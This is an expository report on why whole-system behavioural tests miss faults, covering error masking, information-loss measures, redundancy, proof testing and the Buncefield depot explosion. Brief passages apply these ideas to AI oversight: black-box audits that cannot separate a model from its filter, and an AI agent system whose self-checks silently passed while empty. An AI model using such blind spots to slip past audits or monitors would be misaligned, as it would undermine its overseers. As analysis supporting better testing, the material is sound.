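# Limits of behavioural testing: why tests of a whole system can miss faults

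## What a whole-system test can and cannot show

Behavioural testing means judging a system by what it does. A tester gives the system inputs and checks whether the outputs are correct. In a whole-system test, the tester does this to a complete system without examining the parts inside it. A test drive is a whole-system test of a car, and a trial purchase is a whole-system test of an online shop.

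A system can pass many whole-system tests while one of its parts is defective, and a failed test often doesn't show which part caused the failure. Computer scientists have written about these limits since at least the 1960s and have developed other checks to compensate for them, such as testing each part separately or proving from the design that a part must work.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers give "fault", "error" and "failure" separate meanings, usually based on those in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect in a part of a system or in its design, whether or not it has had any effect yet. An error is a wrong state that a fault produces inside the running system. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone outside the system can observe.

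Suppose a thermostat has a sensor, a controller and a heater. The sensor uses a table to convert an electrical signal into a temperature, and the controller turns the heater on if that temperature is below a target. The table contains a mistake that makes the sensor read 5 degrees too high whenever the room is below 10 °C. This mistake is a fault, and it is present from the day the thermostat leaves the factory.

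At 18 °C the fault has no effect; Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. One winter night the room cools to 6 °C and the sensor gives 11 °C. That wrong number is an error. With the target at 20 °C it does no harm, because 6 and 11 are both below 20 and the heater comes on as it should. But if the owner is away and has set the target to 7 °C to keep the pipes from freezing, the controller compares 11 with 7 and leaves the heater off, which is a failure.

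Many errors disappear in this way before they reach an output that anyone checks, an effect known as masking. What counts as a failure also depends on which part of the system is observed. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system, so the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system around it. Anyone watching the sensor sees it fail at 6 °C whatever the target is, but the heater appears to work correctly until the owner goes on holiday.

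### Levels of testing

A whole-system test of the thermostat puts the finished device in a cold chamber, where a tester sets a target temperature and watches the heater. With the target at 20 °C, the tester might cool the chamber to 18, 12 and 6 °C. The heater comes on every time, so the thermostat passes. The test misses the fault because it appears only when the room is cold and the target is low.

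In a component test, the tester puts the sensor alone in a cold box beside a good thermometer. The sensor reads 11 °C when the temperature is 6 °C. The target no longer matters, and there is no doubt about which part is wrong. In *Integration and Component-based Software Testing*, a set of lecture slides, Anderson, Pezzè and Young note that, in general, testers can control and observe the most when they test a single unit. They call it "extreme and desperate" to start testing only after every module is in place, partly because failures are hardest to diagnose then.

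Design-based verification examines the thermostat's design without running the device. An engineer can compare the conversion table with the known properties of the sensing element, or prove from the controller's code that the heater comes on for every reading below the target. Such a proof covers all readings and all targets. But it depends on assumptions, such as that the reading matches the room's temperature, and it would not reveal a sensor that cracked on the assembly line.

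Software engineers divide testing more finely. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, an outline of the field, lists unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. In *Understanding Integration Testing*, Pretschner and Gregor (2023) distinguish these levels by what is tested and what it is compared with. A unit test compares one part with its specification. An integration test compares a group of connected parts with a specification that is usually unwritten. A system test compares the whole with its requirements, and an acceptance test compares it with what the users wanted. Pretschner and Gregor point out that testing would be unnecessary if engineers could prove that each stage of development correctly carried out the one before. In practice, requirements change and specifications are incomplete or wrong, so engineers have to rely on tests instead of proofs.

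Component tests can also miss faults, especially in how parts work together. Suppose the sensor sends degrees Fahrenheit and the controller treats the number as Celsius. Each part works as its maker intended and passes its own tests, but the controller reads a 6 °C room as 43 °C and leaves the heater off. Anderson and colleagues describe a real case in version 2.0.48 of the Apache web server, which slowly lost memory on secure connections because one function did not release a data structure created elsewhere in the program. Nothing in the function looked wrong, and they judge the fault almost impossible to find with unit tests.

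### What testers want to know

People test a system to find out whether it has a fault, where the fault is, or how often it will fail in use. Avižienis and colleagues call these tasks verification, diagnosis and fault forecasting, and a test that suits one may be of little use for another.

Finding faults is different from predicting failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compare two approaches in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random in the proportions expected in real use and watches for failures. Debug testing may uncover more faults but barely improve the program's reliability.

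Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure once in a thousand uses, and ten others that each cause a failure once in a million uses. A tester who removes the ten rare faults cuts the failure rate by only about 1%. Operational testing would probably have found the common fault first. It also gives an estimate of the failure rate, provided that the test inputs resemble those in use.

Frankl and colleagues used mathematical models to find conditions under which each approach gives the more reliable program, so neither is better in general. They acknowledge that their measure counts every failure as equally bad. If a rare failure could kill someone, removing it may matter far more than its effect on the failure rate suggests. A run of passes also doesn't give a reliability figure by itself. Bertolino and Strigini observe in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*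 that testers often get from a finite series of results to a belief about future reliability in an arbitrary way.

The location of a fault is less definite than it sounds. Frankl and colleagues argue that programmers in practice identify "the fault" by whatever change made the failure go away, and that countless other changes would have had the same effect. In the thermostat with mismatched units, an engineer could fix the failure by altering either the sensor or the controller. Two teams debugging the same program might therefore list different faults. To decide what to change, they still need to know what passed between the parts, which a whole-system test does not record.

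### What follows from a pass or a fail

A system is correct only if it gives the right output for every input it might receive. One wrong output is enough to show that it is not correct, but tests cannot prove that it is correct unless they cover every possible input.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how many inputs usually remain untested. His university had a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of such numbers, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, without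 looking inside, can try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra ends this argument with a famous corollary: "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." A bug, in the terms used here, is a fault in a program.

Dijkstra concluded that people should stop treating the mechanism as a black box and build programs whose structure makes it possible to demonstrate that they are correct, rather than test more. This was urgent for large programs, because if each component is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With p at 99.9% and a thousand components, that is about 37%.

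The remark is a little too strong. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them, and that even with an infinite set, a pass shows the function is correct for the inputs tried. The second point holds only if the same input always gives the same output. Many programs keep state from one use to the next, so the same input can give different outputs. Avižienis and colleagues say that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and are hard to reproduce even after someone has seen the failure.

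Testers can prove that particular kinds of fault are absent if they make some assumptions. The University of Ottawa's *Testing of component-based systems* (2014), a set of course notes, calls a set of tests complete for a given list of faults if any system that passes them all must be free of those faults. Such sets exist for simple machines that move between a fixed number of states. The basic methods give this guarantee only if the machine as built has no more states than its specification. Extended versions allow up to a stated number of extra states. Both limits are assumptions about the inside of the machine, which outputs alone cannot confirm.

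A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because it proves that there is a fault somewhere, as long as the tester was right about what the output should have been. The fault may be in the specification, since a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still be unacceptable to its users. The Ottawa notes add that a test can also be inconclusive, when the system happens to take a path on which the property being tested never shows.

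### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For the thermostat, the oracle could be a person with a separate thermometer who checks that the heater is on when the room is colder than the target.

Suppose the tester reads the room temperature from the thermostat's own display instead of a separate thermometer. The display shows 11 °C, the target is 7 °C and the heater is off, so the test passes. The tester chose the one input that makes the system fail, but did not notice the failure because the oracle relied on the faulty part.

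Barr and colleagues describe this kind of mistake by comparing real oracles with a perfect one, which always gives the right verdict and which, they say, nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. False alarms from an incomplete oracle take time to investigate, but testers can see them. When an unsound oracle accepts a failure, it leaves no sign of the error.

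Where a precise specification exists, a program can check the output against it. Otherwise, testers may compare the output with that of an earlier version or a second implementation, or settle for a partial oracle, which checks only some properties of the output. Someone testing Dijkstra's multiplier could check that a × b and b × a give the same result without knowing what the result should be, but a multiplier that always returned zero would also pass. Testers can detect crashes automatically because recognising one requires hardly any oracle, but a plausible wrong number can go unnoticed.

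According to Barr and colleagues, none of these aids is available for most industrial testing, so a person has to check each output. Their searches found 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, of which only 56 dealt with what to do when there is no automatic oracle, while 317 dealt with oracles built from specifications. As Dijkstra noted, people use computers largely for work they could not do by hand. In such work, a wrong answer may look no different from a right one. Sometimes the first sign of a failure is the damage it causes, such as a burst pipe.

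### The claim under examination

Whole-system tests are still necessary, because no collection of component tests can replace them for showing that a system does its job. They run the parts together in something like the conditions of use, so they can catch mismatched units, or parts that each meet their specifications but together do not do what the customer needed. With realistic inputs, they also give the most direct estimate of how often a system will fail.

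The narrower claim is that whole-system tests can be a poor way to find and locate faults. A fault that never affects the output hardly matters while the system is used as it was during the tests, but a change in use can expose it, as when the thermostat's owner went on holiday. Evidence is needed to establish how often faults escape these tests in practice and whether other checks would have caught them, and the answers differ between kinds of system.

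This matters for AI models because people judge them mostly by their behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reported that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Auditors with only that access cannot study the parts separately, so they cannot tell, for example, whether a harmless answer came from the model itself or from a filter around it.

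## Faults that run without changing the output

A program can run a faulty line of code and still give the right output, as the thermostat did when it turned the heater on at 6 °C with a target of 20 °C. A test that passes because of this does not reveal the fault, even if the tests run every line of the program.

### From a fault to a failed test

In 1992 the software researcher Jeffrey Voas described three steps that must occur before a test reveals a fault. The test must make the program execute the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong state (an "error" in this report), and the error must propagate to the output. Voas called the second step infection and named the model PIE, for propagation, infection and execution.

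*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) traces the idea to earlier dissertations by Morell and Offutt. The paper uses a later version called RIPR, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. Reachability is another name for execution. Revealability adds a fourth condition, that the oracle must check the part of the result that is wrong.

A test detects a fault only if all four things happen, so the chance that a randomly chosen test detects it is a product, in which the bar means "given that":

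P(detected) = P(executed) × P(error | executed) × P(reaches output | error) × P(oracle notices | reaches output)

Suppose the room is below 10 °C in 20% of the thermostat's tests. The sensor is always wrong in those tests, so the second factor is 1. The wrong reading affects the heater only if the target lies between the true temperature and the reading, which might happen in 10% of the cold tests. If half the testers use a separate thermometer and the rest trust the display, the last factor is 0.5. The chance that a test finds the fault is then 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, and a hundred independent tests would have a 63% chance of finding it. But if every tester trusts the display, the last factor is 0 and no number of tests will find the fault.

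The formula applies to one fault and one random test. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on automatically generated tests, points out that average rates for a whole set of tests do not multiply in the same way. Suppose there are three faulty programs, a, b and c. One test's input could expose a and b, and another's could expose b and c, but the first test expects the wrong output and is useless. The second test still catches two of the three programs. Half the tests are right and each input could expose two-thirds of the programs, so multiplying the averages would give only one in three.

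Nobody knows in advance where the faults are, so Voas's method estimates the factors by simulating faults. Voas and Miller describe the procedure for a single statement in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*. They run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches the statement. Next they make a small change to the statement and count how often the program's state differs afterwards. If it differs in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate for the second factor is 0.345. Then they stop the program just after the statement, put a random value into one variable, let the program continue and see whether the output changes. The results predict how readily random tests would expose a fault in that statement, if there were one.

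### A worked example

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, illustrate the problem with a short function that takes a whole number x. Its first line multiplies x by 3 when it should add 2:

```
x = 3 * x;       // should be x = 2 + x
if (x > 0)
    x = x % 4;   // remainder after division by 4
else
    x = x + 1;
return x;
```

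The table compares the faulty function with the correct one for the first five positive inputs.

| Input | After line 1, faulty | After line 1, correct | Returned, faulty | Returned, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

With input 5, the value after the first line is 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the test passes. Input 4 exposes the fault because the corresponding values, 12 and 6, leave different remainders.

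The same thing happens with every odd positive input. The wrong value, 3x, differs from the right one, x + 2, by 2(x − 1). Two numbers leave the same remainder after division by 4 when their difference is a multiple of 4, and 2(x − 1) is a multiple of 4 exactly when x is odd. Even positive numbers, zero and negative numbers always expose the fault. A tester who picks inputs at random will therefore find it almost at once, but testing only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 will miss it.

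With input 1, the fault produces no error because 3 × 1 and 2 + 1 are equal. Researchers call it coincidental correctness when a run executes a fault and still gives the right output, as happens with both input 1 and input 5. Failed error propagation is the narrower term for runs such as input 5, where an error occurs and then disappears, and this is what masking means here.

Masking becomes more likely when the output is less detailed. Jahangirova and colleagues also consider a version of the function that returns only whether the final x is at least 0. With input 4, the faulty and correct versions both return "true". No positive input now exposes the fault, because a positive number never leaves a negative remainder.

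In *Does the Testing Level affect the Prevalence of Coincidental Correctness?*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) argue that masking makes a program look more reliable than it is, because a later change elsewhere in the code can expose the fault. Suppose an engineer changes the 4 in the example to a 5, for good reasons. Input 5 should now return 2 but returns 0, and the engineer will probably look for the mistake in the new line. Masking also misleads tools that locate faults by comparing passed tests with failed ones.

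### How computations destroy errors

Clark and Hierons (2011) had earlier used almost the same example in *Squeeziness* to explain what causes masking. They say two states collide if the rest of the program turns both into the same output, as it does with 15 and 7. If no states collided, every error would reach the output.

Each step after a fault is another chance for the wrong value to produce the same result as the right one. Suppose an error has to pass through 20 stages, each of which independently passes it on with probability 0.9. It would reach the output with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. A check after the fifth stage would catch 59% of these errors.

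Real stages vary much more than this. Abou Assi and colleagues took 13 faulty versions of a Java mathematics library and ran about 1,000 random matrix calculations on each. Every calculation began with an operation that used the faulty code, followed by two randomly chosen correct operations, such as addition or multiplication. The first operation hid the error in 0.6% of tests, the second in about another 10%, and the third in another 7.6%. But for six of the 13 faults, no operation hid the error in any test, while for one fault the result was right in 842 of 1,000 tests.

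Clark and Hierons proposed a way to measure how strongly a piece of code tends to cause collisions. It uses entropy, a measure of information in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a quantity with n equally likely values, this is simply log₂ n. A deterministic program cannot add information to its input, so the difference between the entropy of the input and that of the output is the amount the program has destroyed. Clark and Hierons call this amount Squeeziness:

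Squeeziness = H(input) − H(output)

Suppose x is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16 before the program computes x % 4. The input has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of entropy. The four possible remainders are equally likely, so the output has 2 bits. The step therefore loses 2 bits, which is its Squeeziness. If x were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024, the step would lose 8 of 10 bits. Adding 2 to x loses no information, because different inputs always give different results.

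Squeeziness describes the code after a fault, not the fault itself. For two different numbers chosen at random from 1 to 16, the chance that the modulo step gives the same result is 3 in 15, or 20%. The fault in the example goes unnoticed more often, for half of all positive inputs, because the wrong value always differs from the right one by an even number.

An older measure, the domain-to-range ratio, divides the number of possible inputs by the number of possible outputs. It is cruder than Squeeziness because it ignores how the inputs are distributed among the outputs. A function that sends six inputs to two outputs always has a ratio of 3, but its Squeeziness is 1.58 bits if three inputs go to each output and 1.94 bits if five go to one output and one to the other. In simulations with randomly generated functions, Clark and Hierons found that Squeeziness had a correlation of more than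 0.96 with the probability of a collision, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the older ratio.

Entropy also predicts masking well in real programs, at least under ideal conditions. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, ran 7.14 million tests on 30 programs. On average, masking affected one test in ten. The best two of their five entropy measures had a rank correlation with the masking rate close to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the measure put every case in the right order. The conditions were ideal because the researchers had complete information about both the entropy and the masking, which nobody has for a large program in ordinary use.

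Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, tried a measure that takes less computation on 18 C programs. They divided the Squeeziness of the whole program by the entropy of its input to get the fraction of information lost. This fraction had a rank correlation of about 0.77 with masking. More detailed measures, calculated separately for the code after each point in the program, did hardly any better. The faults were artificial, so the result may not carry over to the mistakes that programmers make. Still, testers could use a measure of this kind to identify the programs most likely to hide errors, where a run of passes deserves the least trust.

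### Masking in unit tests and system tests

Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier studies that estimate how often masking happens, with rates from about 5% to 78%, though some of these rates include runs in which the fault produced no error. The highest figure comes from 12 real faults in a single C program. Most of the others come from artificial faults, often in the same few small programs.

Jahangirova and colleagues examined whether an error that arose inside a method (a small named unit of a Java program) was still visible when the method finished. They used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real faults from six Java projects. It contains both the faulty and the corrected code, so they could run both versions and compare their internal states.

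Researchers generated up to about 1,000 tests for each fault, which gave 258,372 runs of 329 faulty methods. In 139,010 of these runs, the fault changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, the faulty and corrected methods did not differ at any point the researchers compared. They therefore found no masking, in which a fault changes a method's internal state but nothing visible outside it. When they planted artificial faults in similar methods, they found masking in 3.7% of runs.

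Part of the reason is that many real faults are close to the output. In 35% of the methods, the correction changed the line that returns the result or added a condition under which the method returns or stops. Java programmers also tend to write short methods, which give an error few chances to disappear. However, the researchers did not compare states inside loops, so they would have missed an error that arose and vanished within a single loop.

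They then tested a whole system, the Closure Compiler, which reads a JavaScript program and writes a shorter version of it. It was the only suitable project of the six, because the other five are libraries that other programs use. They fed it thousands of real JavaScript files, which executed only 22 of its 132 faults, so the other 110 could not be detected. The 22 faults gave 528 runs, of which 424 produced a different output. In 60 runs (11.4%), an error occurred but the output was the same.

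This estimate is rough because all 60 masked runs came from four faults, and 41 came from just one. Jahangirova and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 14.4%, but they calculated it as if the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. In eight runs the error disappeared inside the faulty method itself. Their unit-level results missed this because the test generator had produced no tests for the fault involved. The 0% rate at unit level therefore doesn't hold for every fault, even within Defects4J.

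Abou Assi and colleagues studied the same 395 faults and reached a different conclusion about unit tests. They used the tests written by the projects' developers. For each fault, a student or researcher wrote code that reported whether the program's state was wrong just after the faulty line, and two of the authors checked that code. In the five libraries, 580 tests failed, and more than seven times as many (4,187) passed even though the state was wrong. These passing tests made up 30% of all tests that called the faulty method.

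The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Jahangirova and colleagues stopped at the end of the faulty method and compared everything visible from outside it. Abou Assi and colleagues counted a test as masked if the developers' own assertions, the lines in a test that check particular values, passed. They therefore counted an error as masked even if it reached the end of the test but no assertion checked the wrong value. In the RIPR model, such an error had propagated and the oracle had failed to detect it. They acknowledge leaving this distinction for later work. Many of the developers' tests also call the faulty method indirectly, so other code could have destroyed the error after the method finished.

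A fault that a project's existing tests caught at once would have been less likely to enter a collection like Defects4J, so the developers' tests may look worse on the collected faults than on faults in general.

Abou Assi and colleagues also found signs that masking is more common in system tests. Of the tests in which an error occurred, about 88% passed in the libraries and 99% passed in the Closure Compiler, or 89 for every one that failed. However, tests that passed despite an error made up 29% of the Closure Compiler tests that called the faulty method, which was no higher than the share in the libraries.

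Their most direct comparison agrees with Jahangirova and colleagues. They examined 464 system tests that passed despite an error in nine faulty versions of two other Java programs, NanoXML and JTidy. In every one, the state was still wrong when the faulty function finished, and the error disappeared later. The comparison included variables that exist only inside the function, so it may have counted some errors that could not have spread beyond it. Even so, both studies suggest that errors mostly disappear in the code between a faulty unit and the system's output, and an error must get through all of that code for a whole-system test to detect it.

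### Errors that reach the output unnoticed

Du and colleagues separated the errors that disappear from those that the oracle misses. They planted 43,577 artificial faults, called mutations, one at a time in ten open-source Java projects and ran the developers' tests on them, for a total of more than 1.1 million runs. A typical mutation changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". In each run, the researchers compared the mutated program with the original when the faulty method finished and again when the test finished.

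The table gives their results for four of the projects, as percentages of the runs that executed a fault.

| Project | Wrong state when the method finished | Wrong state within reach of the test | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| joda-money | 64.3% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| commons-cli | 73.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% |
| jfreechart | 67.7% | 65.8% | 39.7% |
| jline-reader | 77.1% | 74.8% | 22.0% |

Across the ten projects, 85% to 93% of the errors that left the faulty method were still present at the end of the test. Whether the test then failed depended on the project. In joda-money, nearly all the tests in which a wrong value was observable failed, while in jline-reader about 70% of such tests passed because they didn't check that value.

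The kind of fault also made a large difference. Reversing a condition produced an error in 80% of runs, but moving its boundary by one step did so in only 29%. When Du and colleagues removed a call to a method that returns no value, the effect often reached the test, but the test then failed only about a quarter of the time. In between 25% and 53% of the failed runs, something had already gone obviously wrong by the end of the faulty method, such as the method stopping with an exception.

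These figures probably understate masking in whole-system tests. The researchers did not count errors that vanished before the end of the faulty method, and they looked at everything the test could reach, which is usually far more than a system's final output. The faults were also artificial, and Jahangirova and colleagues had found that artificial faults behave differently from real ones.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looks for the same effects in AI systems. It examines 24 cases in which a language model's written reasoning contained an error but its final answer was correct. In eight of them, the error was in a line of thought that the model later dropped or corrected. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were mistakes in arithmetic or algebra that did not alter the conclusion. In the last two cases, the argument for the answer was wrong and the answer was right by chance.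 Even a perfect oracle for the final answer would have passed all 24. The sample shows why such errors can leave the answer correct, but not how common they are.

Other systems chain several language models together, so that each works on the previous one's output. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how much of a change in a model's input survives in its output. Its measurements were better at ranking the models by how strongly they pass changes on than at predicting the size of the effect. The entropy measures for ordinary programs are also mostly useful for deciding where to look first.

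### Checking intermediate states

A tester can look for these faults by checking the system's state before the error disappears. In the worked example, an assertion after the first line could require the new x to equal the old x plus 2. It would fail for every input except 1, where the new x is correct. For the thermostat, a tester could record the sensor's reading during the whole-system test and compare it with the reading from a separate thermometer.

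Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that checks inside a Java method add little, because in their unit tests an error inside a method was always visible when the method finished. For whole systems, they recommend checks between the units. A good place for these checks may be just before a step with high squeeziness, meaning one that destroys a lot of information, such as x % 4.

Such checks can catch many faults without any new test inputs. In a second study, *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) looked at artificial faults that existing tests had missed. In some projects, adding assertions to those tests could have caught up to 84% of these faults. The researchers compared every value each test could reach in the original and faulty programs, excluding values that change from run to run, such as the time of day. This produced a huge number of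 possible assertions, but 1.1% of them were enough to catch all the faults that the full set could catch.

This success depended on having a correct copy of the program, from which the researchers could get the expected values. Someone testing a new program has no such copy. Taking the expected values from the program itself would build its existing faults into the tests. For input 5, the assertion after the first line would check for 15. So the right intermediate values have to come from a person or a specification, and specifications often describe only what the whole system should do.

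Checks on internal values also tie the tests to one design. If an engineer reorganises the code without changing what it does, some assertions will fail and need rewriting. Voas and Miller recommend that modules expose more of their internal state so that testers can check it. They admit this conflicts with the usual advice to hide a module's inner workings, a practice that makes software easier to move between systems and reduces mistakes at the interfaces between modules.

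Finding the best places for checks takes computing time as well. The first study by Du and colleagues needed more than a week on one computer, partly because they ran the unaltered programs another 11 million times to find values that vary by chance. The tool that Voas and Miller describe takes time proportional to the square of the number of statements, so analysing 1,000 statements together would take ten times as long as analysing them in ten separate modules of 100.

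Intermediate checks can also be faulty. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system with many automatic checks on its own state. The program that ran the checks looked for their code under one name, but 67 of them stored it under another, so for months those 67 ran empty and passed. The mistake went unnoticed until someone deliberately broke the system to test a new check, and the check still passed.

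## Failed parts hidden by redundancy and protective layers

The errors described so far disappeared because a later calculation happened to give the right result. Engineers also build systems to hide failures on purpose. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, defines redundancy as providing alternative parts, identical or different, so that any one can do the job whatever has happened to the others.

Redundancy makes whole-system tests less informative. If one part fails and another takes over its function, the system still behaves correctly and passes the test, but it has lost its safety margin. Engineers call this kind of hidden fault a latent failure. A filter around an AI model can similarly hide a fault in the model.

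### Two sensors instead of one

Suppose the thermostat's maker adds a second sensor, and the controller now turns the heater on if either sensor reads below the target. Each sensor has a 1% chance per year of sticking at a high reading, independently of the other. After a year there are three possibilities:

- Both sensors work: 0.99² = 98.01%
- One has stuck: 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%
- Both have stuck: 0.01² = 0.01%

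At least one of the two sensors has failed in 1.99% of thermostats. A tester who puts the thermostats in a cold chamber and watches the heaters will notice only the 0.01% in which both sensors have failed, or about one in 200 of those with a failed sensor. The others pass, but a thermostat with one failed sensor has a 1% chance of losing its heating in the next year, 100 times the chance for a thermostat with two working sensors.

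Dead sensors also accumulate if nobody looks for them. After ten years, each sensor has a 9.6% chance of having failed, so the chance that both have is about 0.91%. If someone tests each sensor separately every year and replaces the dead ones, both can be dead at once only if they fail in the same year. The chance of that happening at any time in the ten years is about 0.1%.

These figures depend on the sensors failing independently, which is often untrue of similar parts and even of separately written versions of a program.

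### Devices that wait for an emergency

Many protective devices do nothing until there is an emergency. A valve that should close when a tank is too full may stay open for years, and during that time a working valve looks the same as a stuck one. Chemical plants and refineries therefore run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal these hidden failures. Engineers rate a device by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work if an emergency comes at a random time.

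The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group named after the safety standard IEC 61508, derives the usual formula. Suppose a device fails at a constant rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, repairing it if necessary. Just after a test, the probability that it has failed is 0. After a time t, the probability is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises in a straight line to λT just before the next test, then drops back to 0. The average is

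PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If a part fails at a rate of 0.01 per year and is tested yearly, the average probability that it has failed undetected is 0.5%. Testing it every four years would raise that to 2%.

For two independent channels (complete devices, either of which can do the job), the probability that both have failed is λ²t². If staff test both on the same day, this averages λ²T²/3, or about 0.0033% in the example. Multiplying the two channels' separate averages would give only λ²T²/4, which is too low because each channel's probability of having failed peaks at the same time, just before the test.

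Testing the channels at different times avoids this. If the tests are half an interval apart, the average falls to 5λ²T²/24, or about 0.0021%. The 61508 Association points out that staggering the tests also lets staff who find one dead channel check the others immediately for the same cause.

All these formulas assume that someone tests each channel, so the design has to allow such tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor protection systems to be redundant and testable in service. In 1985, NRC staff found that some older plants could not test their protection systems as completely during operation as other plants could.

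### Faults that a proof test cannot reveal

Rausand and Lundteigen list the simple formula's assumptions in their lecture slides *Imperfect Proof-Testing*. The test must reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every hidden failure and cause no new ones, and any repair must leave the device as good as new. They say these assumptions are unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives several reasons why tests miss failures (*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*). Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials, or can't be done while the plant is running. Some test methods don't check redundant channels properly. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in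 *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming tests find every failure is overly optimistic in many applications.

Rausand and Lundteigen define proof test coverage, C, as the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that the test can reveal. The rest stay hidden until an emergency or a complete overhaul, which happens at a longer interval, L. The formula then has two terms:

PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

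The first term covers failures that the proof test can reveal, and the second covers those it cannot. In one example, a device has a failure rate of one per million hours, is tested yearly with 80% coverage, and is overhauled every ten years. The table compares this case with three others.

| Coverage | Test interval | From failures the test can reveal | From failures it cannot | Average probability of failure |
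|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 0.44% | 0% | 0.44% |
| 80% | 1 year | 0.35% | 0.88% | 1.23% |
| 80% | 1 month | 0.03% | 0.88% | 0.91% |
| 90% | 1 year | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.83% |

With 80% coverage, the 20% of failures that the test cannot reveal cause 71% of the risk, because they stay hidden ten times as long. Raising coverage to 90% while still testing once a year reduces the risk more than testing every month at 80% coverage.

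HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the same effect for a valve, using made-up failure rates. Staff can test the valve fully only when the plant shuts down every four years, which gives an average failure probability of 3.2%. Also closing it part of the way every three months lowers the probability to 1.5%. This partial test can find a stuck valve early, but not one that fails to close completely, so even hourly partial tests would not lower the probability below 1.4%.

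Rausand and Lundteigen describe how engineers estimate the coverage figure from historical records of each type of failure and expert judgement of how likely the test is to detect it. They warn that even a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic figure.

### The high-level switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and could trigger alarms at three levels as the tank filled. An independent switch, set above those levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and shut off the pipeline.

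The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the two agencies that jointly regulate major industrial hazards in England and Wales, describes how the gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. The display stopped changing while the tank went on filling, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all relied on the gauge. The independent switch also failed to respond. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

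The switch had a lever for testing it. Raising the lever set off the alarm, just as the tank's floating lid would if it rose too high. Afterwards, the tester was supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there. The lever also had a third position, below the horizontal, which was useful only on switches that detect low levels and which disabled the switch on Tank 912.

The manufacturer had not made clear what the padlock was for. Staff at the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could be left in the lowest position or fall into it after a test, so the switch could pass its test and be out of action minutes later. The λT/2 formula assumes that the probability of failure drops to zero after each test, but here the test could cause the failure.

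Normal operation did not reveal the problem, because the switch was needed only if no one stopped a delivery in time. The gauge had failed more visibly, sticking 14 times in the three months or so before the accident, but supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle again. They did not enter these incidents in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

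The COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge increased dependence on the switch, which was itself often inoperable, and that this in turn increased dependence on the gauge. Managers did not consider the two problems together. In 2004 they had kept Tank 912 in use for about three months after learning that its previous switch did not work, and a neighbouring tank had run for at least nine months without one. The control-room screen also showed an emergency stop button that had never been connected. Some supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button.

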